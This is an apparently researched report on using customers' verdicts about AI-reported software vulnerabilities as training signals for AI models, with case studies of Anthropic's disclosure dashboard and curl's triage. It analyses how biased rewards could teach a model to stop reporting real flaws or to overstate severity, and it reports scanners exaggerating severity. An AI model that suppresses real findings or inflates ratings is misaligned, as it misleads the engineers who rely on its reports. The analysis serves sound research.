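# Training AI models on verdicts from customers who have reasons to dispute findings

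## How a customer's verdict becomes a training signal

AI systems that look for flaws in other people's work are now common commercial products. A company gives one access to its source code, and the system returns a list of claims, such as that an attacker could read a database or skip a login check. Similar systems can check accounting records or manufactured goods. Someone at the company then has to decide which claims are right. AI developers have good reason to want those decisions, since they come from people who know the work being checked and could help train the next version of the model. But those people may also be better off if a claim is judged to be wrong.

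In this report, a *finding* is a claim by an AI system that a specific flaw exists in something a partner owns or maintains. A *partner* is a company, project or team that receives and judges findings, whether or not it pays for the service. A *verdict* is the partner's recorded answer to a finding. *Triage* is the work of checking findings, sorting them and deciding which need action. A finding is *disputed* when the partner denies the flaw's existence, importance or severity, rightly or wrongly.

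Claude Security, a product of the AI company Anthropic, scans a customer's code and reports vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. It might report that a page behind a login is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through an input field. If an engineer at the customer decides the finding is wrong, they can dismiss it as a false positive and add a short note. According to Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude Security*, the finding then stays closed, with the change kept in its history. If a later scan finds the same flaw, Claude recognises that the customer has already dismissed it and does not reopen it, and none of these steps requires anyone to check whether the engineer was right.

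The stored mark changes a model only if the developer uses it in training. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. In training from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, the developer converts the judgments into a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs with a high reward more likely. Often the developer also trains a second model to predict people's judgments and uses it to score outputs that nobody has reviewed. Either way, the algorithm receives only the reward, with no record of whether a finding was true.

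A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let η be the probability that a finding describes a real flaw, α the probability that the partner calls a real flaw "not real" (the false denial rate), and β the probability that the partner confirms a flaw that is not there (the false confirmation rate). If a confirmation earns a reward of 1 and a denial earns 0, the expected reward for reporting the finding is

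η(1 − α) + (1 − η)β.

With an honest and infallible partner, α and β are both zero and the reward is simply η, the chance of being right. Suppose instead that α depends on the cost of repair, a case of noise that varies with the item, while β is fixed at 5%. If a finding is 90% likely to be real but expensive to fix, and the partner denies such flaws 40% of the time when they are real, its expected reward is 0.545. If a finding is only 60% likely to be real but cheap to fix, and the partner denies such flaws only 5% of the time when they are real, its expected reward is 0.59. The figures are invented, but they show how training could favour the weaker claim without anyone intending it.

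### What "not real" can mean

The calculation treats a verdict only as a judgment of whether the flaw exists, but a partner who writes "not real" may mean any of at least five things.

| What the partner means | Does the flaw exist? | What a model could properly learn |
|---|---|---|
| There is no defect | No | Its claim about the code was wrong |
| There is a defect, but it has no effect on security | Yes, as an ordinary bug | It read the code correctly and misjudged the harm |
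| The behaviour is outside what the product promises | It depends on the promise | A rule about this product |
| We already know about it | Yes | Nothing about truth, only that the report was not new |
| We will not fix it | Yes | Nothing about truth, something about the partner's priorities |

A single button covers all five because each removes the item from the queue. The button records what the partner did with the finding, so a trainer who treats it as a record of what the partner believes will often be wrong.

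Some products, such as Snyk's security scanner, distinguish an "invalid" finding from an accepted risk. Snyk gives the example of a website that supports older encryption so that more visitors can connect. The scanner is right that the encryption is weak, but the site's owner has business reasons to keep it. Other products make the distinction less clearly. Corridor, a code-security product, tells users to mark a finding that is "not actually a problem" as "Won't Fix", and adds that this feedback helps to improve detection. *Triage workflow*, the manual of a different scanner, uses "won't fix" for a real flaw that is out of scope to repair. If a model were trained on records from both products, its training data would use "won't fix" for both false findings and real flaws.

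Claude Security gives users four reasons to choose from when they dismiss a finding (false positive, accepted risk, duplicate, or other), which is more informative than a single button, but the explanatory note is optional. The UK government's *Security Alerts Guidance* requires developers both to choose a set reason and to write a comment explaining it. Still, the customer picks the reason and faces no penalty for picking the wrong one. *Code-scanning dismissal ledger*, from the small software project Assay, instructs reviewers to admit when they are merely accepting a risk and not to "dress it up" as a false positive. One project's rule is little evidence of how common this mislabeling is, but the project evidently thought it worth forbidding.

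OpenAI's company-wide scan of its own systems shows how much this merging matters. *The defender’s window is closing* reports that 37% of findings were duplicates, while the false-positive rate was 0.81% after OpenAI tested findings in running software. The two percentages may not share a denominator. Even so, a one-button record of the scan would have contained many negative marks for flaws that other reports had correctly described. OpenAI also had to separate findings that did not reproduce from tests that could not run properly, which is a sixth thing "not real" can mean.

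### Three routes into a model

A verdict can influence later behaviour as context, through a filter, or as reward.

On the context route, the developer gives the model extra text to read before the next scan for the same customer, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI describes this approach for Codex Security, its tool for finding and patching vulnerabilities. The tool writes a threat model for each project, a short account of where attacks could enter and what the software trusts. OpenAI says that when a user changes a finding's criticality, the tool can use that feedback to refine the threat model and improve precision in later runs. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* calls the document "scan context" for future scans and prioritisation. Users can also edit the threat model directly. Cursor's code-review tool works similarly, turning reactions to its comments into written rules.

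A filter between the main model and the partner decides which findings the partner sees and in what order. It may be a fixed rule or a smaller model trained on past verdicts to predict which findings people tend to accept. The software company GitLab had a similar idea when it named its dismissal feature "Feedback". GitLab's *Secure Architecture* explains that the original intent was to gather users' reactions and possibly use them to raise the signal-to-noise ratio. Claude Security handles dismissed findings with the simplest kind of filter, which suppresses one known finding in one project and does not generalize to other findings or projects.

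Anthropic also describes a context route, but it starts with an explanation from the user. If a finding describes an attack that is impossible in the partner's environment, the user can explain this to Claude in the project's chat and ask it to update the threat model, which changes what later scans look for. Dismissing a finding in Claude Security without an explanation only closes that finding, whereas in Codex Security a changed rating alone may be enough to affect later scans. A reviewer who suspects that a verdict is self-interested can test the user's explanation, but a changed rating gives them almost nothing to test.

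The reward route uses verdicts in training to change the main model's weights. Neither company describes doing this with the verdicts its security product collects, and no public source known in December 2026 shows a leading laboratory training model weights on partners' verdicts about reported flaws. The nearest case is Cognition, a maker of coding agents, which worked on aligning the training reward for its bug-finding agent, SWE-check, with how users behaved in in-house trials. Among other statistics, it examined how long people took to switch away from the agent after starting it. But these users were testing early versions internally, not ruling on flaws in a product they were responsible for.

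The routes differ in how many people a wrong verdict affects and how easily it can be corrected. A false denial that enters a threat model weakens the scans of the partner who gave it, and someone can find and delete the sentence. A partner can also reopen a finding it dismissed. Once a false denial has changed the weights of a general model, it affects everyone who uses that model and can't be removed by deleting a sentence.

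### What the data terms permit

No developer reports using the reward route, so the contracts are the best evidence of whether one could. Both companies exclude business data from training by default but allow exceptions.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on inputs or outputs from its commercial products by default. This includes Claude Security, which Anthropic sells on its Enterprise plan. The exception is for customers who explicitly report feedback, for instance with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or who otherwise choose to allow training. Anthropic then keeps the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. An organisation's owners can switch the buttons off. Anthropic does not say whether dismissing a finding counts as feedback, but its examples (a thumb, a bug report) suggest something more deliberate.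 According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company does not train on replies to the short satisfaction survey in Claude Code, its programming agent.

Under the feedback rule, Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the customer who gave it before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but it also means trainers can't discount verdicts from a partner whose denials have been unreliable, because they can't tell which verdicts came from that partner.

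The Development Partner Program offers verdicts a wider route into training, because participating organisations agree to share their Claude Code sessions for purposes that include training. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* limits sharing to Claude Code traffic through Anthropic's own API, and retention to two years. The contract clause in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* is broader and covers data the customer submits to "the Services". Under the narrower wording, dismissals inside Claude Security are not shared. But Anthropic also offers a separate security plugin that runs within Claude Code. A participating organisation that used the plugin through that API would apparently share those sessions, including whatever its engineers typed about the findings.

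OpenAI has the same default for its business products and programming interface, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Organisations that use the interface can opt in to sharing feedback, evaluation data, fine-tuning data or full inputs and outputs, although Enterprise customers cannot share inputs and outputs this way. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists the benefits some organisations get in return, including free evaluation runs, cheaper use of certain customised models and, for eligible accounts, up to 10 million free tokens (fragments of text, the unit of billing) a day on smaller models. OpenAI may train on content from individual accounts unless the user opts out. Its *Codex Security* lists Pro, an individual plan, among those with access, so a lone developer's verdicts might be open to training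 while a bank's are not. However, OpenAI has separate training controls for Codex and does not say how they apply to a changed severity rating.

### Who gains from a denial

The most obvious drawback of confirming a finding is that the customer then has to repair the flaw. The repair takes engineers away from other work and may break something else. Even small repairs add up when there are many of them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected partners access to its strongest security models. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that those models found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching could not keep pace. A team with such a backlog has a strong incentive to close items quickly, and denying a finding is a quick way to close it.

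Customers may also dispute a finding to avoid the consequences of confirming it. Many contracts set repair deadlines by severity, so a customer gets more time by lowering the rating and has no deadline if it denies the flaw. A company that pays outside researchers a bounty for each valid flaw saves that money when it rules a flaw invalid. A written confirmation can be used in a later lawsuit as evidence that the company knew about the flaw, and it can embarrass the company if it leaks. Customers may also want better scores on security dashboards. SAFE, which scores companies' security risk, lets customers mark a finding as accepted and, depending on the reason, excludes it from the score. These motives are inferred from what customers stand to lose and do not show that any particular customer has lied.

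Disclosure law is the easiest item on this list to overstate, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a good example. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, roughly software and connected devices, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within one month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and manufacturers must also inform affected users. The reporting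 duty covers products already on the market, while most of the Act's other obligations don't apply until 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026).

An AI system's finding does not by itself trigger a duty to report. The recitals printed with the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) define active exploitation as cases where the manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a breach. They add that manufacturers should not be required to report flaws found through good-faith testing. A partner that confirms an ordinary finding therefore does not have to report it under Article 14. Under Article 17, notifying does not in itself increase liability.

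The Act does give partners some indirect reason to deny findings. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the duty depends on knowledge, and advises manufacturers to settle what counts as becoming aware and who makes that assessment. If attackers later exploit a flaw that a partner has confirmed in writing, the partner will find it hard to claim that it did not recognise the attack. A stored verdict of "not real" would make that claim easier to defend, but only somewhat, because anyone may report an exploited flaw to the authorities, and the response team must then tell the manufacturer.

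### Who gains from a confirmation

Partners can also be biased toward confirming findings. A security team that wants a larger budget benefits from a long list of confirmed flaws, and so does the manager who chose the scanner and has to justify the bill. An engineer who dismisses a flaw that attackers later use will have to explain the dismissal, but few people lose their jobs for confirming a harmless one. If the tool supplies a patch, accepting it may take less effort than proving it unnecessary. Confirmed flaws presumably also strengthen a project's case for outside help, such as a share of the $35 million in usage credits that Anthropic has committed to open-source security, partly for patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects.

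The developer also has a stake in the results, because a high confirmation rate helps sell the product. OpenAI advertised that during Codex Security's trial period, false positives fell by more than 50% across all repositories and findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%. It did not explain who had decided that a finding was false. If customers decided, the improvement could come from better analysis, from withholding findings that customers dislike, or from both, and readers cannot tell which from the percentages. People with a fair complaint also press developers to report less. Open-source maintainers told OpenAI that their problem was too many low-quality reports, and OpenAI responded by favouring high-confidence issues that maintainers could act on quickly. Under that policy, a real flaw that is obscure and slow to repair is less likely to be reported.

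### Interest in the record and interest in the model

These motives fall into two kinds, depending on what the partner wants its verdict to affect. A partner with an *interest in the record* cares how this finding is recorded. The company with a contractual deadline is an example, since it would deny the flaw even if the developer never trained on its verdict. An *interest in the model* is a stake in how verdicts change the model's future behaviour. For example, a partner tired of warnings about old encryption may deny the latest one, hoping the model will stop giving them.

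Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) explains that users can dismiss findings with documented reasons, so that future reviewers can trust earlier decisions, and can export findings to tracking and audit systems. Both features are sensible, but they also mean that someone who writes "false positive" may be writing for an auditor, even if the verdict is later used to train a model.

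A partner's stake in an accurate model often favours honesty. When its verdicts are used as context, a partner that lies damages its own future scans, and one that wants to catch real attacks will not do that lightly. When verdicts are used as reward, the harm from the same lie would spread across every user of the model, and the partner that lied would bear only a small share. So it seems that verdicts which are fairly trustworthy as context could become less so as reward, because the partner has less stake in the model's accuracy but just as much interest in what the record says.

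Even so, a partner who denies a finding may be right. Partners know things about their systems that a scanner can't read in the code, such as which services the internet can reach, what a firewall blocks, and what the product's documentation promises. Anthropic warns that Claude writes its threat model from the code, so it can miss deployment context and patterns the customer has accepted. Maintainers of open-source projects such as curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have rejected many AI-written reports because they were wrong. If a developer treated every denial as an evasion, it would train its model to dispute correct denials.

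When a customer marks a finding as invalid, Snyk investigates. If the customer is right, Snyk corrects the detection, and if not, it contacts the customer to explain how an attacker could exploit the flaw. This takes staff time for every denial, which will be hard to sustain at the volumes AI scanners now produce. A less labor-intensive version would vary the effort according to what the partner is claiming. The partner is normally the best authority on claims about deployment, such as "Nobody outside the company can reach this service." For claims about the code, such as "This overflow cannot happen," a test in a running copy of the software can often settle the matter, regardless of what the partner would prefer.

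## What records of AI-reported software flaws show

Companies rarely publish their verdicts on reported flaws. Open-source projects review many such reports in public, so most of the evidence on how often people dispute an AI system's findings comes from these projects. Acceptance rates in their records range from 11% to 99%, and much of the difference comes from who judged the findings and what they counted as acceptance.

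### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

Besides giving partners its Mythos models under Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026, Anthropic searches open-source code itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. It publishes running totals for this second effort on a dashboard. For 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures:

| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
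|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six outside security firms |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers, by replying |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers, by releasing a fix |

None of these totals counts the maintainers' verdicts. A report counts as acknowledged once a maintainer replies, even to deny the flaw, and some maintainers fix flaws without replying. The 94.2% reflects the verdicts of the outside firms, which did not review most of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly and warns that these may contain false positives. The other 1,862 went out after a firm had confirmed them.

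Anthropic engaged the six firms to reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report. A firm that wants more of this work has some reason to please Anthropic, although it would lose credibility with maintainers if it kept confirming false findings. These motives are inferred. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the "true positive rate" as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. Anthropic's reason is that the firms answer first, and nobody knows until later whether the maintainer thinks a flaw is worth fixing.

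Anthropic concedes that a firm may have marked a finding wrongly in either direction, and it considers patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted an early version of the same page in May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November the share was 12%.

The firms have looked at only 17% of the candidates, and this sample is not random because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws. The rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other 31,590 candidates.

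The recent rise in the confirmation rate does not show that the findings improved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the dashboard listed 5,008 reviewed findings on 26 August, of which 4,576 (91.4%) were confirmed. Over the next ten weeks, the reviewed total grew by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433. A firm cannot confirm more findings than it reviews, so some older findings must have changed status or dropped out of the count. Even if the firms had confirmed every new finding, the rate would have risen to only 93.2%, not the 94.2% these totals give. Anthropic did not explain the difference in its notes on the November update.

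Most of Glasswing's results don't appear on the dashboard. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the project's total at 129,000 or more verified flaws, over twenty times the number the firms have confirmed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find flaws in their own software and quietly patch them, nothing appears in the public record. These partners have contracts, customers and auditors to consider, and outsiders can't see how they responded to the findings.

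### VulnCheck's criticism

A week after the November update, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published a hostile analysis of it titled *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity wrote that maintainers had fixed just 217 of 37,966 findings. He added that 1,654 findings were duplicates (1,670 in another part of the post) and that Anthropic had withdrawn 419 more, and he asked how a true positive rate of 94.2% could be consistent with that.

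The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. In early November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 217 were marked "fixed". The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen, who checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's, treats the 217 as part of the 629. Garrity's research also suggests that the ledger is out of date. He had traced 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, and noted that this was more than twice the ledger's count of fixes.

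The ledger shows very few recent fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in September. The total rose by 15 over the next two months, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. But the count doesn't distinguish maintainers who agree with a finding but have no time to fix it from those who think the finding is wrong.

Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. He took their sudden rise, from two in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. According to Anthropic, a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that describes the same bug as another of its own findings. If a finding repeats an issue already known elsewhere, Anthropic lists it as withdrawn. A duplicate can therefore describe a real bug, but it inflates the totals. In November, Anthropic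 lowered three totals, including the number of reports sent, after finding that they included many duplicates.

Press coverage made the categories even harder to tell apart. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, subtracted the duplicates and withdrawals from the ledger and called the remaining 5,276 entries validated vulnerabilities. Anthropic had sent out many of these reports without outside review, so no one had validated them. Anthropic had not answered his request for comment when the article appeared.

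Cornelißen concludes that VulnCheck's individual numbers are correct but don't fully support its interpretation, because it applies a rate for reviewed findings to a total that is mostly unreviewed. He also points out that VulnCheck's post ends with an advertisement for its own products. Cornelißen has a stake too, since he runs a small AI scanning service and contrasts its 120 carefully checked findings, 80% of them now fixed, with Anthropic's mass reporting. He and Garrity agree that the work of checking is moving to the maintainers.

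### Reports sent without human review

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and that its reviewers had checked about 6,000. Anthropic responded by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the reports straight to the maintainers. Other AI agents cross-check the findings first, but no person does. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so the maintainers judging its reports are better staffed than most.

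Before the launch, Anthropic had the penetration testers who normally review its reports check a sample of the scanner's findings. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OSS Scanner* that of 97 findings from 48 projects, 85 were good enough for a regular report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was false. So 99% of the findings were real, and 88% were real and not duplicates. He notes that the sample came from an early version of the scanner, that the reviewers were working on Anthropic's behalf, and that the sample contained only findings the scanner had rated critical or high. It therefore left out medium and low findings, which produce most of the tedious work in triage.

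The maintainers Anthropic quoted were, on the whole, pleased with the reports they received. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, which makes an encryption library, said that 72 of 74 reports were valid and that five became CVEs. Anthropic also acknowledged complaints that the scanner exaggerated severity and misunderstood what some projects aim to protect.

OSS Scanner removes one of the motives for denial described earlier, because an unreviewed report has no deadline. The usual 90 days before publication begin only if Anthropic later confirms the finding by hand. A maintainer who wants to avoid the work can leave the report unanswered. A developer hoping to train on verdicts cannot tell from that silence whether the finding was right.

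### How curl judged 45 reports

The most complete public set of verdicts comes from curl, the data-transfer tool. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI-generated reports for years, at first mostly to complain about them. In May 2026 he received the results of a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. According to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*, the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team decided that four were false positives or had no effect on security and the fifth was a low-severity flaw.

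By autumn the problem was the number of reports. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) described the main maintainers as overloaded and announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, while serious ones would stay private. He hoped outsiders would help assess reports and check fixes.

According to the same post, the curl team had considered dismissing every low-severity report but saw that this would not work, because the CVE system's appeals process lets somebody else register a real vulnerability if a project refuses to. Stenberg still intended to decline more reports on the ground that the flaws hurt no users. He meant flaws that depend on the strange sequences of options AI models construct, which no real application is likely to use or which fail so visibly that any programmer would notice at once. He argued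 that registering such flaws makes work for curl and for everyone who has to respond to a CVE without protecting anyone.

Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, described the public procedure. A maintainer first tags each report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then replaces the tag with "none", "low" or "medium", where "none" means either no security risk or one too slight to count as low. Anyone can object, and a convincing argument can reopen the decision. He asked readers to take part, partly to "help the curl project stay honest".

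Two days later, on 5 November, OSS Scanner sent an automated message reporting 45 security vulnerabilities in curl. Max Dymond, a fellow maintainer, had signed the project up in late October. The scanner rated one vulnerability medium and 44 low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs separately, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg published the results. He posted the 45 reports as public issues over several days to lessen the impact on his colleagues.

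Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports the team's initial verdicts. The team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including one that the scanner had rated medium. It labeled 36 findings "just a bug" and judged that three were not bugs. The last finding was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

VulnCheck had published an interim count on 9 November, when the team had decided that 19 of 34 public reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine open. The later total of confirmed vulnerabilities is five, so at least one verdict probably changed during the discussion, as an open procedure is supposed to allow. The interim count did not show that most of the rejected reports described real bugs.

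Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many things as vulnerabilities. Of these reports, 80% turned out to be "just a bug", compared with about 43% of ordinary reports to curl earlier in the year. He warned that the project's higher requirements affect the comparison. The totals don't show how many of the 36 would have passed as low-severity vulnerabilities in the spring.

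Nothing in this record suggests that the curl team misreported. Stenberg announced the stricter standard before the reports arrived, and the team published each report with its verdict and invited objections. It also began fixing the bugs it refused to call vulnerabilities, and only eleven reported bugs were outstanding after two weeks, so calling them bugs saved it little work. The maintainers did have an interest in fewer CVEs, and Stenberg said so openly, but he also argued that fewer CVEs would be better for everybody else.

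### Two labels from the same verdicts

To train a model on curl's answers, Anthropic would first have to choose the question. Ouska's remark about wolfSSL allows a rough comparison.

| Question behind the label | curl, 45 reports | wolfSSL, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Did the report identify a real problem? | 41 (91%) | 72 (97%) |
| Did it lead to a vulnerability record? | 5 (11%) | 5 (7%) |

The wolfSSL and curl projects had similar experiences, although Anthropic quoted wolfSSL as a satisfied user and VulnCheck cited curl as evidence against the scanner. A larger share of curl's reports than wolfSSL's became registered vulnerabilities. The comparison is rough because Ouska did not define "valid" and several reports can share one CVE, but it shows how much the result can depend on the question asked.

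Each choice has a drawback for training. If the reward is 1 for a confirmed vulnerability and 0 for anything else, the average reward for the curl reports is 0.11. Of the 40 findings that get 0, 36 correctly pointed to a bug, yet they get the same reward as the report that had everything backwards. A model trained this way could learn not to report bugs that maintainers want to fix. If the reward is 1 for any real problem, the average is 0.91, but the model gets the full reward for calling 36 ordinary bugs vulnerabilities, which is the habit Stenberg complained about.

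A better record would include a separate verdict on each claim in a report. The scanner made one claim about what the code does and another about how serious the flaw is. It was right about the code 41 times out of 45, but the team accepted its severity rating only four times. The two kinds of verdict could be used to train two different things, and curl's labels are detailed enough to provide both, which a yes-or-no button would not have done.

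Because curl's standard has risen, a developer who pooled its verdicts from the spring and the autumn might find the same kind of flaw labelled "low" in one half of the data and "none" in the other. Both labels would be honest, but the model could not reconcile them unless the developer also recorded which rule was in force. Projects do not all move in the same direction. wolfSSL registered 8 CVEs with its release 5.8.4, then 15 with 5.9.0 and 22 with 5.9.1, and attributes the growth to a rise in real vulnerabilities since autumn 2025.

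### Triage outcomes as training signals

Bugcrowd, a platform through which outside researchers report flaws to companies for a reward, says that some firms have been collecting verdicts without permission. It linked a number of accounts to security organisations that appeared to be using its triage service to train AI systems. The accounts repeatedly submitted reports with little detail, and the firms used Bugcrowd's decisions as reinforcement learning signals, which are rewards that teach a model what counts as a valid finding. This breaks the platform's terms of service.

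The accusation bears directly on the reward route, but it is limited evidence. Bugcrowd named no firm, published no data linking the accounts to any training run, and said only that the firms "appear" to be doing this. It also has a commercial interest in discouraging bulk submissions, because its staff have to read them. It reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, which it also blamed on inexperienced researchers with AI tools and automated pipelines.

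If the account is right, the people supplying the labels did not know they were doing so. They therefore had no reason to try to influence the model, which removes one source of bias, but an interest in what the record showed would still affect their labels. The reports that lacked evidence would also have made poor training data, because a triager who rejects a report for lack of evidence has not found that the flaw is absent.

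Bugcrowd responded by banning accounts it identified as farming submissions. It also reviews accounts after ten consecutive invalid reports and requires proof of identity after ten invalid reports in total. These measures will make it harder for a firm to get a steady supply of free verdicts, but they will also burden honest newcomers whose first reports fall outside the rules.

### Why bounty programmes reject reports

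Decisions on bounty platforms follow rules that outsiders may not see, and they sometimes depend on who submitted the report. For *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from the bounty platform HackerOne. Companies had accepted 8,542 of them and rejected 1,400. The companies' own reviewers made these decisions, and they had to fix and often pay for whatever they accepted.

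Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons companies rejected reports of flaws that expose information. Some reports were false or could not be reproduced. Others described something real that the company considered harmless, intended, outside the programme's scope or a supplier's responsibility. In one case a reviewer marked a genuine exposure of file paths as merely "informative" because it affected a system the programme did not cover. Zheng and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shafigh and colleagues, who found enough out-of-scope findings among 1,028 invalid reports to build a classification of them.

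The researchers then tested whether a model could predict the verdicts. RoBERTa, a small language model trained on about 8,000 of the reports, recognised 96% of the accepted reports in the test set but only 43% of the rejected ones. GPT-5, without such training, recognised 28% of the rejected ones. Within the information category, GPT-5's score rose from 29% to 86% when the researchers showed it similar past reports together with the reasons for rejecting them. The model needed the reviewers' unwritten rules, which a description of each programme's scope did not supply. This suggests that developers who plan to train models on verdicts would benefit from collecting the reasons for them too.

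To look for bias, the team searched for pairs of reports that described nearly the same flaw but received different verdicts, and found 259. The reporter with the higher reputation on the platform got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two reporters had equal reputations. The team also examined reports that RoBERTa had classified as invalid. Human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation reporters.

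The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that reviewers favour people they trust. It may be, but there are two other possible explanations. HackerOne calculates reputation from past verdicts, adding points for accepted reports and removing them for invalid ones, so better outcomes raise reputations, even if reputations also affect outcomes. The search also matched reports by text and type of flaw, without requiring the same company to have judged both. In the example the paper describes at length, two reporters used nearly the same demonstration against different websites. Palo Alto Software fixed the flaw, while Kubernetes replied that no sensitive action on its site was at risk, and both verdicts may well have been correct.

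A reputation effect would matter for AI findings because scanners acquire reputations too. A team that has seen ten bad reports from a tool will probably read the eleventh more skeptically, so its verdict will partly reflect the first ten. The study can't show whether this happens with AI systems, or how companies behave in private. It covers only reports that were later made public, and a company that had denied a flaw for bad reasons would be reluctant to publish the exchange.

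### Vendors' severity scores and independent ones

Judgments of how severe a flaw is are easier to compare than judgments of whether it exists, because several parties often rate the same flaw's severity on the same scale. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which breaks severity into eight components, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and what privileges the attacker needs first. Companies that register their own vulnerabilities rate them, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared some of these ratings with its own.

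NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for wolfSSL Inc* (2025) found that 76.8% of wolfSSL's component ratings agreed with its own, apparently 43 out of 56. The disagreements did not all favour the vendor. For one flaw, wolfSSL said an attacker would need high privileges, which made the flaw look milder than NIST's rating of low privileges did. But wolfSSL also said the damage from that flaw could spread beyond the vulnerable component, while NIST found this unclear and chose the less serious rating. A company trying to play down its flaws would be unlikely to choose the more serious one. This evidence covers only one vendor and a handful of flaws, and NIST has since replaced the report.

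The gap between the finder's and the maintainer's severity ratings looks much wider for AI findings. Cornelißen repeats an analysis he found in VulnCheck's post, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These figures are second-hand and may describe different sets of findings. Anthropic's ledger includes a maintainer's rating only where the maintainer provided one, typically by publishing an advisory. Maintainers who considered a report worthless would not have published an advisory for it, so the gap could be larger than it looks.

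The direction matches Stenberg's experience that human reporters almost never understate a problem. Reporters gain from high ratings and owners from low ones. We would expect them to disagree even if only one side were exaggerating, and we can't tell which side that is from the disagreement alone.

### One denial rate, several causes

The notation from the previous section shows how little a denial rate reveals. With η the probability that a finding is real, α the false denial rate and β the false confirmation rate, the share of findings that a partner denies is

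ηα + (1 − η)(1 − β).

Suppose a partner denies 20% of the findings it receives and never confirms a false one. This could happen because 80% of the findings were real and the partner judged every one correctly, or because all of them were real and it wrongly denied a fifth. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would measure the 20% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The share of findings that are real, η, also depends on the definition of "real". For curl's 45 reports, η would be about 0.11 if "real" means a real vulnerability, or about 0.91 if it means a real problem.

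Even if a denial were known to be false, the record would not show why it was made. Workload alone could produce many false denials. GitHub told CyberScoop that it was tightening its definition of a complete report because so many submissions lacked a working demonstration or relied on unrealistic attacks, and Cloudflare's chief security officer complained that every speculative finding takes up someone's attention. A tired reviewer who rejects a thin report about a real flaw makes the same database entry as a manager who rejects it to avoid missing a deadline.

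If partners deny flaws that are expensive to repair more often than other flaws, that would suggest self-interest but not establish it. Such flaws may also be harder to demonstrate, or may lie in old code that few people use, and either could lead an honest judge to reject them more often. Anthropic's ledger comes closer to allowing a usable comparison, because for some findings it holds separate severity ratings from Claude, an outside firm and the maintainer. An investigator could start with the findings on which the firm and the maintainer disagree, but would still have to examine the flaws themselves, since the firm works with Anthropic and the maintainer may know something about the software that the firm does not.

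## What biased verdicts do to a learning system, in theory

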